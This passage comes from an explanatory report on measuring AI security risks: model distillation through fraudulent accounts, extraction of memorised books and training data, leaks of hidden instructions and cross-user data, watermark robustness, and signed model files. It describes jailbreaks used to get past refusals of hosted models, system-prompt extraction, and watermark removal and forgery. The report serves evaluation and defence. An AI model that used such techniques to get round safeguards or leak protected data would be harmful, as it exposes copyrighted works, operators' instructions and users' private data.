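OpenAI published much less. Johnson reports that OpenAI's post cites no technical evidence linking the core group of users to Moonshot, and that the company declined to share more "for security reasons". OpenAI also said it didn't know whether all the activity came from one actor. The 15,000 users are therefore not a count of Moonshot's users, since some may have been unconnected people trying the same trick. Some may even have been researchers, as Panfilov and colleagues were testing a related weakness in early July.

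Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. It declined to comment on Anthropic's September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which Anthropic also accuses, didn't respond to requests for comment, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Ministry of Commerce said on 9 September that the US accusations had no factual or legal basis. It also called distillation a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. That is true, and Anthropic agrees, but it doesn't address the allegation about fraudulent accounts.

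The accusers have their own interests. Anthropic competes with these companies, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and argues that its findings strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China. Computer Weekly points out that American developers also face claims that they trained on other people's work without permission. None of this makes the counts wrong, but it is a reason to have them checked independently.

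Outsiders can check some claims of extraction against release dates. NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train its R1 and V3 models. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1's release early that year, so it can't have contributed to the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions, but their list doesn't distinguish between versions. Business Today raises the possibility that Moonshot used OpenAI's models to help train Kimi K3. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, eight days before the surge that OpenAI reported, so only the earlier, low-volume activity could have contributed to the released version.

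Researchers can also look for traces of the teacher model in the suspected student's output. When Panfilov and colleagues started K3's reasoning with a short fragment of Claude's, the rest of K3's reasoning and its answers shifted towards Claude's style, and some answers were almost identical to Claude's. They warn that their analysis can't establish that distillation caused this. A model might pick up the same habits from the many Claude transcripts that people have posted online.

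Such a comparison should use a downloaded copy of the suspected student model where one exists. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot sometimes answered its customers with Claude, a researcher who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service might have been comparing Claude with itself.

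## Measuring leaks of training data, hidden instructions and user data

Data extraction means getting a system to reproduce particular text that it shouldn't reveal. A single answer can do harm if it contains a customer's phone number, whereas copying a model's skills takes thousands of ordinary answers. The extracted text may come from the training data, the operator's hidden instructions or other people's files, and each source needs its own test. Operators store hidden instructions and customers' files as ordinary text, so staff can compare them directly with the model's answers. Training data affects the answers only through the model's weights, and whether a passage comes out depends partly on chance.

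### Matching a passage

The usual test uses 100-token passages from the model's training data. Testers give the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and check whether it continues with the other 50 (about 37 words). The extraction rate is the share of passages for which it does.

Most earlier research counted only exact matches as leaks, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). By that rule, a model that writes "Mom" where the book has "Mum" hasn't leaked the passage. Near-verbatim matching allows a few differences, such as up to five inserted, deleted or replaced tokens. Testers should state how many they allowed, because allowing more differences catches more leaks but may also count more coincidences.

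Whether a test counts tokens or whole snippets can affect the measured leak rate even more than the matching rule does. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) studies models that fill gaps in a text instead of writing from left to right. When researchers hid tokens at random positions, one such model recovered 56.22% of the hidden tokens, but it recovered every hidden token in only 0.37% of the snippets. Using the 56% figure as a leak rate would be misleading, because much of it comes from missing words that are easy to guess from the words around them.

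### Why one try isn't enough

Many published extraction rates come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and so gives the same answer every time. But customers can ask again and may get a different answer. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that accounts for this, using the same formula as for repeated jailbreak attempts. If a model produces a passage with probability q on each try, the chance of at least one leak in n tries is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With q = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the chance is 63%, even if a single greedy test finds nothing.

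Hayes and colleagues show that a greedy test, which always takes the model's most likely next token, can miss a leak. Pythia 12B reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token ending, then went wrong because the correct token ranked second. With random sampling, it produced the whole ending 16.2% of the time, so an attacker would need about six tries on average.

Testers who can see the model's probabilities can calculate q without running all those tries, by multiplying together the probabilities of the correct tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a 90% probability, q is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. An operator can do this for its own model, but outsiders who test a hosted model usually have to send requests and count the leaks.

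On 10,000 emails from the training data, the difference was large:

| Model | Emails extracted by greedy decoding | Emails extractable with enough tries |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

(The right-hand figures have a ceiling because the researchers let the models choose only among the 40 likeliest tokens at each step. A passage that needs the 41st can never appear.)

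Greedy decoding can also exaggerate the risk from someone who asks only a few times. If we count only emails with at least a 50% chance of appearing, Pythia 2.8B took about 17 tries per email to reach its greedy rate. The two methods can also rank models differently. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but less with repeated tries. All these models are small and old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

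The number of tries a test should allow depends on how easily an attacker could check the data. A thief can check a credit-card number elsewhere, so one correct number in 1,000 tries is still useful. Someone trying to recover a page of a novel can't easily tell which of 1,000 versions is real.

### Books recovered from downloadable models

An average over random passages can hide that a model has memorised a few works almost completely. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models that anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training. They started a new 100-token passage every ten characters through each book and calculated q for the second half of each passage. *Coverage* is the share of a book's characters that fall in at least one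 second half with q above a chosen threshold.

| Model | Book | Coverage, q at least 1% | Coverage, q at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.08% |

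Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. Most of the 200 books, like *Sandman Slim*, were barely memorised, so a test on a few random books would probably have missed the heavily memorised ones. An operator should therefore run separate tests on the works or records whose leak would do the most damage.

Coverage also depends on how much of the book the attacker already has. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50 tokens of context to nearly 80% with 800 tokens.

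The test supplies the real text before every passage, so high coverage doesn't mean that someone could read the book this way. To check whether they could, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only a few words of the first *Harry Potter* book and let it continue from its own output. It produced nearly all of the 304 pages, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect copy. They chose this book because the model had memorised it thoroughly, and they describe the result as an extreme case.

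### Books recovered from hosted models

Hosted models have refusals and filters that a downloaded model may lack. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four hosted models in August and September 2025. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that were nearly identical to the book's text and in the same order. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The costs shown include generating the text but not any jailbreak.

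| System | Share of the book recovered | Cost | Jailbreak attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | None |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | 5,179 |

The safeguards greatly affected the results. GPT-4.1 took about 20 times as many jailbreak attempts as Claude, then refused to continue after the first chapter. Its refusals were inconsistent, though, and the researchers recovered more text by starting afresh at each chapter and retrying after refusals. The 4.0% therefore partly measures how persistently GPT-4.1 refused, and the model may have memorised much more of the book. Gemini's filter against reciting copyrighted text also interrupted early runs until the researchers changed their settings.

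Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the four systems, because they tuned the settings separately for each one and mostly reported the single run that recovered the most. *Harry Potter* was an unusually bad case. Most experiments on the 11 books still in copyright recovered 10% or less, but Claude reproduced two of those books almost entirely, along with two older books that are out of copyright. The systems have since changed or been replaced, so the results don't show what a current model would leak.

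A percentage can also make a leak look small. The 4.0% from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words. Grok 3 produced 1.3% of the much longer *A Game of Thrones*, or about 3,700 words. It makes sense to publish the word count and the longest continuous passage as well.

### Memorised or merely predictable

Researchers disagree about whether a match between a model's output and its training data proves a leak. Some treat any overlap as a leak. Others argue that a match may be a coincidence, because a good model can write text it has never seen. Both could be right about particular cases, since almost any model can finish a common phrase but very few could guess a whole page.

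Testers can find out how often coincidental matches happen by running the same test on comparable text that the developer can't have used for training. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, did this with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data with 5,000 from articles dated after the training data ended.

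| Length of the ending | Match rate for training passages | False-positive rate from comparison passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

Coincidence could account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate for short endings (1.84 ÷ 7.54) and almost none of the rate for long ones. Even the 0.04% came from a single comparison passage that turned out to be in the training data.

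The comparison passages also show how high q has to be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If only four of the 5,000 have a q at least as high as the passage under test, the probability that a comparable passage from outside the training data would have a q that high is at most (4 + 1) ÷ (5,000 + 1), or about 0.1%. This probability applies to each passage separately, so someone who tests 10,000 passages that the model never saw at this threshold should expect up to about ten false claims of memorisation.

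The method depends on how well the two sets match. Articles from 2024 mention newer people and events, which might make them slightly harder to predict even for a model that has memorised nothing. Comparison text can also contain older material. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues had to remove Edgar Allan Poe quotations from a recent *Hunger Games* novel to use it as the comparison for the first one.

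A match between a model's output and a text doesn't show which document the model learned the text from. In tests by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, Microsoft's Phi 4 reproduced four parts of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, although it wasn't trained on whole copyrighted books. The four parts were widely copied quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

A dispute in 2026 shows how much a measurement of leaked training data can depend on the rules for matching. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book after fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) objects that the measure counted matches of only five words, pooled from 100 outputs for every excerpt. The researchers had also given the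 models detailed summaries of the excerpts, from which a model might rebuild short phrases. They removed matches that copied five words in a row from a summary, but a model can still take separate words from a summary and put them in the book's order.

The paper doesn't include a run of the same procedure on books published after the models' training, so nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% is coincidence. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, it reported coverage of 20–51% although no single output matched more than 20 consecutive words of its excerpt. Cooper doesn't supply the comparison either, and accepts that the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction. Cooper also co-wrote most of the studies described above and so has a stake in their stricter standard. The objection is still strong, because testing the procedure on the newer books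 could have shown it to be wrong.

Comparison text can show that a model has memorised a passage even when nobody could realistically extract it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker with 100,000 tries at each passage could reliably extract exact copies covering only 12.3% of the book. Some of the other passages had a chance of around 10⁻²¹ of being extracted on each try. At 1,000 tries a second, reliably extracting one of them would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The relevant figure for security is the 12.3%, reported with the number of tries it assumes.

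### Membership inference

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was included would reveal the diagnosis.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of this risk. Consider two invented attacks, each tested on 1,000 records from the training data (members) and 1,000 others:

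| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Members correctly identified | 600 | 100 |
| Other records wrongly called members | 400 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Share of accusations that are correct | 60% | 99% |

Attack A is more accurate, but its answers are only a little better than guesses. Attack B identifies 100 people in the training data almost with certainty. If only one record in 1,000 were in the training data, about 9% of the records that B flags would be correct, compared with 0.15% of those that A flags.

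In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini and colleagues (2022) recommend reporting an attack's true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. Earlier papers often gave results at false-positive rates between 3% and 40%, which Carlini and colleagues consider too high to matter in practice. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, one well-known attack, LOSS, identified none of the examples that were in the training data, although random guessing would have found 0.1% of them. *LeakBoost* (2026) describes the stricter measure as the convention in recent work.

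The Wikipedia test on OLMo 2 32B, a larger language model, identified about 2.7% of the training passages from their 50-token endings, at a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. This is 27 times better than chance, but the test missed more than 97% of the passages. A positive result is therefore informative, but a negative one is almost no evidence that a passage wasn't in the training data. The test checks only whether the model can continue a text word for word, so an attack designed specifically to detect membership in the training data might find more.

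### Planted strings

An operator that trains its own model can avoid much of the difficulty of finding good comparison text by planting *canaries* in the training data. A canary is a unique string, such as a made-up account number, that staff add to test whether the model later outputs it. A string of 16 random letters and digits has about 8 × 10²⁴ possible values, so a model that produces the canary without seeing it in the conversation has almost certainly memorised it.

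Staff can also look for memorisation that doesn't appear in the outputs. Hayes and colleagues describe an earlier method that ranks the canary among other possible strings by the probability the model assigns to each. The operator might generate a million strings in the same format, plant one at random in the training data as the canary, and rank them all after training. If training had left no trace of the canary, it would have a one-in-a-million chance of ranking first. The 999,999 unused strings are an ideal comparison because the canary was chosen from the same set at random.

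If a canary never appears in the outputs, that shows only that the testers failed to extract it with the requests and number of tries they used. The model may have memorised it and need a different request, or an output filter may have blocked it. It may also be less exposed than real data, since models leak text more often when it occurs many times in the training data. Wren's operator could allow for repetition by planting 900 canaries, with these invented results:

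| Copies of each canary | Canaries planted | Canaries that leaked within 1,000 tries each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0 |
| 10 | 300 | 4 |
| 100 | 300 | 57 |

The top row justifies an upper limit of about 1% (3 ÷ 300) on the share of such strings that would leak if they occurred once. That limit doesn't apply to a phone number that appears in a hundred email signatures, for which the 19% in the bottom row is a better guide. Even 19% may be too low, because a name and address in the surrounding text can help an attacker more than the text around a random string does.

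### Hidden instructions

Leaks of hidden instructions are easier to test for because the operator has the exact text. Suppose Wren's instructions are 500 words long, and testers try to extract them in 200 sessions. Eight sessions reveal 50 words and one rule each, and two others reveal 450 words and eight rules each.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of protected text recovered | 1,300 words ÷ (200 × 500) | 1.3% |
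| Largest share recovered in one session | 450 ÷ 500 | 90% |
| Sessions with a leak | 10 ÷ 200 | 5% |
| Leaks per session | 24 disclosed rules ÷ 200 | 0.12 |

The average makes the instructions look well protected, although two testers recovered nearly all of them. An attacker needs only one good session and can publish the result, so the largest share recovered in any session is usually the most important figure. Testers should also combine what they recovered in different sessions, since ten fragments that each cover a different tenth of the text add up to all of it.

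A count of matching words misses leaks that are translated or paraphrased. If the model gives its hidden instructions in French, an attacker learns the rules, but the measured share of text recovered is close to zero. An output filter that looks for phrases from the instructions has the same weakness. If the test and the filter compare phrases in the same way, the test will report no leaks however many translations get through. A reviewer should check which rules an answer reveals as well as which words it repeats.

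Testers may also count a leak that didn't happen, because a model may invent plausible instructions when someone asks for them. Stock phrases such as "be helpful and polite" could match the real instructions by chance, so testers should count only text that is specific to Wren. A canary in the instructions makes some leaks easy to spot, but a model can leave out the canary and reveal the rest.

The length of a leak is a poor guide to its severity. If 500 words of hidden instructions include a one-word password, leaking only the password may be worse than leaking the other 499 words.

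### Other people's data

Many assistants search a store of documents and add what they find to the model's input. A *cross-user disclosure* happens when one customer receives information that only another is allowed to see. Testers can measure this by placing canaries in the files of one set of test accounts, then using a different set of accounts to ask about those files.

In an invented test of 1,000 such sessions, Wren's search fetches a forbidden file in 12, and the canary appears in the answer in three. The disclosure rate is 0.3%, but the search breaks the access rules in 1.2% of sessions. In the other nine sessions, the model receives the file but happens not to quote the canary. The operator should report both rates and repair the search, because another customer's question might well have led the model to reveal the file's contents.

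Finding no disclosures in 1,000 independent sessions would give little reassurance for a service of Wren's size, because that result would be compatible with a rate of 0.3%, or 6,000 of its 2 million sessions a day. The operator doesn't have to rely on a sample if the log records which files each search fetched, because software can then check every fetch against the list of people allowed to see the file. This check covers all searches, including those in which nothing leaked, but it misses files whose permissions are wrong and data that passes between users by another route, such as a shared cache.

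For real disclosures, the operator should count both the sessions in which data leaked and the people whose data leaked. A count of sessions alone would treat an answer containing one customer's address the same as an answer containing 5,000.

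## Measuring provenance checks on outputs and on components

Once a customer has downloaded an image from Wren, the operator can't filter it, log what happens to it or take it back. It can only mark the image beforehand, so that anyone who comes across it later can find out where it came from. The operator also needs a way to check whether the model files, datasets and software it downloads from other organisations are what their publishers released.

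### What the result of a check means

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI, publishes the standard for content credentials. When Wren produces an image, the operator's server writes a short record, such as "made by Wren with generative AI", adds a hash of the image, and signs the record with a private key that only the operator holds. A program that later checks the credentials recomputes the hash to see whether the image has changed, tests the signature with the matching public key, and looks for the signer on a list of trusted organisations. C2PA's software has three possible results, according to its documentation on docs.rs, and a file with no credentials makes a fourth:

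| Result | What the program found | What the result doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | The record and file are intact, and the signer is on the trusted list | That the record is true |
| Valid, signer unknown | The record and file are intact, but the signer isn't on the list | Who the signer really is |
| Invalid | The program can't read the record, or the file no longer matches it | That anyone meant to deceive |
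| Absent | No credentials | That a person made the file |

Even the best result mainly concerns the signer. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust on the signer's identity, and a C2PA white paper (2025) explains that credentials don't establish whether the recorded history is true. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its credential service after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture the camera hadn't taken. A checking program would have reported that picture as trusted until Nikon revoked the certificate.

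An invalid result often has an innocent cause, such as a photo editor that changes the image without updating the record. Operators should therefore count invalid files separately from confirmed forgeries.

A watermark detector produces a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which it reports a mark. The operator can also have the detector abstain when the score is close to that threshold. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of the watermark in Google's generated images, treats this option as part of the design. If the detector finds no mark, a person may have made the image, but it may also have come from another company's model or lost its mark after it was generated.

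A missing mark is not evidence that a person made the file. Anyone who wants to pass off a generated image as a photograph can use a tool that adds no credentials, or remove the credentials by taking a screenshot. A checking page that shows "no AI detected" for unmarked files will mislead people, and "no mark found" would be more accurate.

### What to measure

In action MS-2.7-005, NIST asks organisations to measure the reliability of watermarks, cryptographic signatures and digital fingerprints, and of checks on the integrity of models. It also asks for the rates of false positives and false negatives "in content provenance" and of true positives and true negatives "for verification", but sets no target for these rates.

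In a watermark test, a "positive" can reasonably mean either an image that carries the watermark or an image that came from Wren, and the choice greatly changes the results. Suppose one of Wren's older API routes doesn't add watermarks. A detector that finds nothing in an image from that route is right under the first definition but has produced a false negative under the second. The first definition suits a test of the detector, and the second suits a test of the whole system.

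| Measure | Formula | How to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Share marked | Outputs with a readable mark when they leave the service ÷ all outputs | Check a random sample from every product and API route |
| Survival | Marked files that still carry the mark after an edit or upload ÷ all marked files edited or uploaded | Upload test files and download them again |
| True-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate | Marked files that the detector flags ÷ all marked files, at a threshold that flags, for example, 0.1% of unmarked files | Run the detector on a marked and an unmarked set |
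| Removal rate | Tries that defeat the detector and leave the file usable ÷ all tries | Hire testers to remove the mark |
| Forgery rate | Unmarked files on which testers make the detector report a mark ÷ all files they try | Hire testers to fake the mark |

The first three measures form a chain. If Wren marks 90% of its images, 40% of those marks survive until someone checks the image, and the checker's software finds 95% of the surviving marks, then:

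share verifiable = 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 34%

An operator that published only the 95% would be describing its detector accurately, but two thirds of Wren's images would still reach people with no usable proof of their origin. Multiplying the rates also shows which repair is worth making:

| Change | Marked | Surviving | Detected | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 40% | 95% | 34% |
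| Mark every image | 100% | 40% | 95% | 38% |
| Build a perfect detector | 90% | 40% | 100% | 36% |
| Double the survival rate | 90% | 80% | 95% | 68% |

Each rate has to apply to the files that passed the previous stage. If Wren's unmarked files are mostly videos, and videos also lose their marks more often than pictures do, a survival rate measured on pictures will be wrong for the mixture. A watermark's survival is hard to separate from its detection, because the only evidence that the mark survived is that a detector finds it. The evaluator can measure the two together.

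At a 34% verification rate, a missing mark is also weak evidence that an image did not come from Wren. If a website has 1,000 images, 300 from Wren and the rest made by people, checkers can verify about 103 of the 300. That leaves 897 images without a verifiable mark, of which 197, or 22%, came from Wren. Finding no mark therefore lowers the chance that an image is Wren's only slightly, from 30% to 22%. Even that small reduction is unjustified for an image posted to deceive people, because the person who posted it had a reason to remove the mark.

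A second kind of mark can make up for much of the loss. If Wren also adds a watermark to the same 90% of images, and detectors find it in 86% of them after upload, then about 82% of all Wren's images carry at least one mark that a checker can read. This assumes that the two marks fail independently, which is reasonable for screenshots because they remove credentials but not necessarily watermarks. It is less reasonable for heavy cropping.

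### Choosing the threshold for a watermark detector

Testers should fix a low false-positive rate and then count how many marked files the detector finds, as in tests of membership inference. NIST AI 700-1 includes this measure among its metrics for detectors of generated text.

To set Wren's threshold, testers could run the detector on 10,000 unmarked images and choose the score that only ten of them exceed. Those images should include edited photographs and pictures from other companies' models, because either may score higher than untouched photographs. Ten false positives give only a rough estimate of the false-positive rate, with a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The testers should then confirm the rate on a new set of unmarked images.

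A platform that checked 100 million photographs taken by people each day, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, would wrongly flag 100,000 of them. Companies also use different watermarks, and IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, points out that people who check images currently have to run each company's detector in turn. If 82 companies each had a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and the errors were independent, about 8% of photographs taken by people would set off at least one.

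### The SynthID results

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the text version of SynthID, Google's family of watermarks. A language model usually has several plausible next words to choose from. SynthID uses a secret key to give those words scores that look random, then makes the high-scoring ones more likely to be chosen. A detector with the key checks whether a passage's average score is unusually high. In a live test on nearly 20 million answers from Google's Gemini, users rated watermarked and ordinary answers about equally.

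Watermarking text requires enough words and enough freedom in choosing them. An answer to "What is the capital of France?" can hardly carry a watermark, so evaluators should report detection rates separately for short and long texts, and for factual and creative ones. Thorough rewriting or translation can also remove a watermark.

By October 2025 Google had applied the image version to more than ten billion images and video frames. That figure measures implementation. To measure how well the watermark works, Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the variant that Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of everyday edits, such as compression, added noise and geometric changes. The table gives true-positive rates with the average false-positive rate held at 0.1% on the most severe edits. StegaStamp and WAM (Watermark Anything) are older systems from other developers.

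| Edits | SynthID-O | WAM | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All kinds, at random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% | about 72% |
| All kinds, at full strength | 99.72% | 83.37% | about 67% |
| Noise only, at full strength | 99.96% | 100% | 100% |
| Geometric changes only, at full strength | 99.97% | 76.04% | about 16% |
| Several edits combined, at full strength | 98.06% | 55.96% | about 27% |

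StegaStamp detects every mark under noise but misses most of them after geometric changes, so an operator that tested only noise would have missed this weakness. SynthID-O's results vary much less across types of edit. But Google ran the comparison, and Gowal and colleagues hand-picked the edits while developing SynthID, so the other systems may have been less well prepared for them. The test also didn't include deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

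The watermark's side effect is visible damage to the image. Gowal and colleagues collected 10,000 human ratings for each system, half of them on unmarked images, and compared how often people saw faults with and without the mark. SynthID-O added the fewest faults and StegaStamp the most. Automatic quality scores were a poor substitute for human ratings, because some systems that scored well on them were rated badly by people.

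SynthID-O's mark can also carry 136 bits of data, which could identify the model or customer that produced an image. After edits of random strength, the detector read 99.59% of the bits correctly. If the errors were independent, all 136 bits would be right in only 57% of images. The true share is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in badly damaged images, and error-correcting codes, which the test didn't use, could repair some of them. Still, an operator that wants to trace images should measure how often it recovers the complete identifier.

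### Removal and forgery

Attacks by independent researchers have been much more effective against watermarks than everyday edits are. Kassis and Hengartner (2025), in *UnMarker*, attacked seven image watermarks without access to their detectors and reduced the detection rate for even the most resistant one to at most 43%. Forgery is also practical for some kinds of watermark. Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, transferred a mark to unrelated images using just one marked example. Neither result gives a rate that applies to all watermarks, so an operator has to have its own tested.

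Both measures need a condition on quality. Turning an image into a grey square removes the watermark but also destroys the image, so it shouldn't count as a success. The report should also give the hours testers spent and the number of times they queried the detector, for the same reasons as in a jailbreak test.

Forgery is worth measuring separately because it does a different kind of harm. Someone who puts Wren's mark on a genuine photograph of a crime can make the photograph look fake. Gowal and colleagues suggest storing a fingerprint (a compact numerical summary) of every generated image and accepting a mark only if the image also matches a stored fingerprint. However, a larger store produces more accidental matches.

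Access to the detector also affects the result. An attacker who can check images with the detector learns at once whether a removal attempt has worked, so Gowal and colleagues list query limits as a protection. In October 2025 Google offered verification only to trusted testers, but a month later it opened image checks to the public in its Gemini app. Some laws now also require public detectors. A removal test run before a detector's public release may therefore understate today's risk.

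Old watermark versions stay relevant for years because Google can improve its detector at any time but can't change the watermark in an image that people have already downloaded. The operator should keep testing every version still in circulation and report the weakest result.

### What platforms keep and show

Credentials are useful to the public only if the websites people use preserve and display them. The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had credentials, and posted it to eight social platforms. None kept the credentials intact or showed them to users, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Only YouTube displayed a notice, which vaguely mentioned altered or synthetic content and was visible only to viewers who opened the description. A test with one clip can show that a platform strips credentials, but not how often it does so.

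Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested a larger sample. In its first audit, in October 2025, it published 516 posts with generated images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them (33%) correctly. Pinterest did best, labelling 55% correctly. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool.

The second audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 22%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Some failures happened before upload, since Meta didn't seem to add credentials to images and videos from its own meta.ai site. In that case the share marked was zero, and platforms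 had no credentials to read.

These figures aren't survival rates, because a platform can keep credentials without showing a label. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. A platform can also label a file that has lost its credentials, because it found a watermark or the user declared the file AI-generated. An audit that downloads each post again and inspects it could report separate shares for credentials kept, marks recognised and labels shown.

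The device Indicator used for the upload also affected the result. In earlier testing, Indicator found that saving a generated video on a laptop before uploading it could strip the metadata. An auditor who uploads every file straight from the generator will therefore overestimate how many marks survive ordinary use.

The shares also leave out false labels on human-made posts, so a platform that labelled every post as AI-generated would score 100% in such an audit. The auditor should also post photographs taken by people, including some retouched with ordinary software, and report how many get an AI label.

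### Marking duties in the European Union and California

The law now requires many operators to mark their outputs. These are the main dates as they stood in early December 2026:

| Date | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Providers of generative systems new to the EU market | Mark audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form |
| 2 August 2026 | Providers with over a million monthly users, in California | Hidden mark, optional visible label and a free public detector, for images, video and audio |
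| 2 December 2026 | Providers of systems already on the EU market before August | The same EU marking duty |
| 1 January 2027 | Large online platforms, in California | Detect standard provenance data in the content they distribute |
| 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras and recorders for sale in California | Offer a hidden mark in what new devices capture |

The EU marking duty comes from Article 50(2) of the AI Act. An amendment gave older systems four extra months, and *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a note of 3 December by the law firm William Fry, confirms that this period has ended. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) describes the Californian duties now in force, and the California Legislature gives the dates for platforms and devices. Californian law doesn't cover text, according to the National Law Review, so an operator that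 sells only a writing assistant may have a marking duty in the EU but not in California.

A voluntary code sets out how to comply in Europe. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) reports that the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted it as adequate. Providers can use another method but must then show that it meets the law. According to the law firm Freshfields, the code in practice requires at least two layers of marking. Exceptions include free-form text, which can't carry metadata. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors interoperable, so that a checker doesn't have to try each one.

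The code comes closer to requiring a measurement than most frameworks in this field. The law firm PLMJ reports that signatories must demonstrate low detection error rates on varied samples, including content from other companies. The signatory still has to choose the metric and argue that its error rate is low. PLMJ also reports that the code treats watermark detection in free-form text as less reliable and lets only specialists access it. This matters to developers that now have to mark text. One of them is Anthropic, which in August set out its plans for marking Claude's text, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

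Early compliance was patchy. For Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS audited 13 large providers after the August deadline. They found no dedicated public detector for seven of them. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the images from the company's own generator. Recognising unedited images from the company's own generator is about the easiest test for a detector, since SynthID-O and several older systems scored 100% on it in Google's comparison. The audit selected providers for their traffic, so smaller companies could do better or worse.

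### Signed model files and software

An operator that builds on other people's components needs to know where they came from, just as someone checking a photograph does. But the operator can require better evidence because it controls the machines that load the files and can refuse any file without a valid signature. A missing signature on a component can therefore count as a failed check.

A model's publisher computes a hash of every file in the model, lists the hashes and signs the list. The operator's server recomputes the hashes and checks the signature before it loads the model. The Open Source Security Foundation, a software-industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. For ordinary software packages, a project can keep a list of exact versions with their expected hashes, and the installer rejects any package that doesn't match.

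| Measure | Formula | Data source |
|---|---|---|
| Share verified at loading | Loads in which the server checked the component and it passed ÷ all loads | Records from the servers that load models and packages |
| Failures investigated | Failed checks for which staff found the cause ÷ all failed checks | The same records and the incident log |
| Altered files caught | Planted altered files that the server refused ÷ all planted altered files | Tests by staff who don't run the servers |

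The check should happen at loading because somebody could alter a file after the operator downloaded it. Suppose Wren's servers load models 12,000 times in a month and verify 11,400 of them, or 95%. The other 600 loads come from one research cluster where engineers switched the check off to save time. An attacker who learns this needs to alter only the copy on that cluster, so the operator should name the unverified routes as well as publish the percentage.

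The choice of denominator matters for software too. Wren's programs might use 40 packages that its engineers chose and another 360 that those packages need. If the operator verifies all 40 but only 216 of the 360, its coverage is 100% of the packages the engineers chose and 64% of all 400 packages in use.

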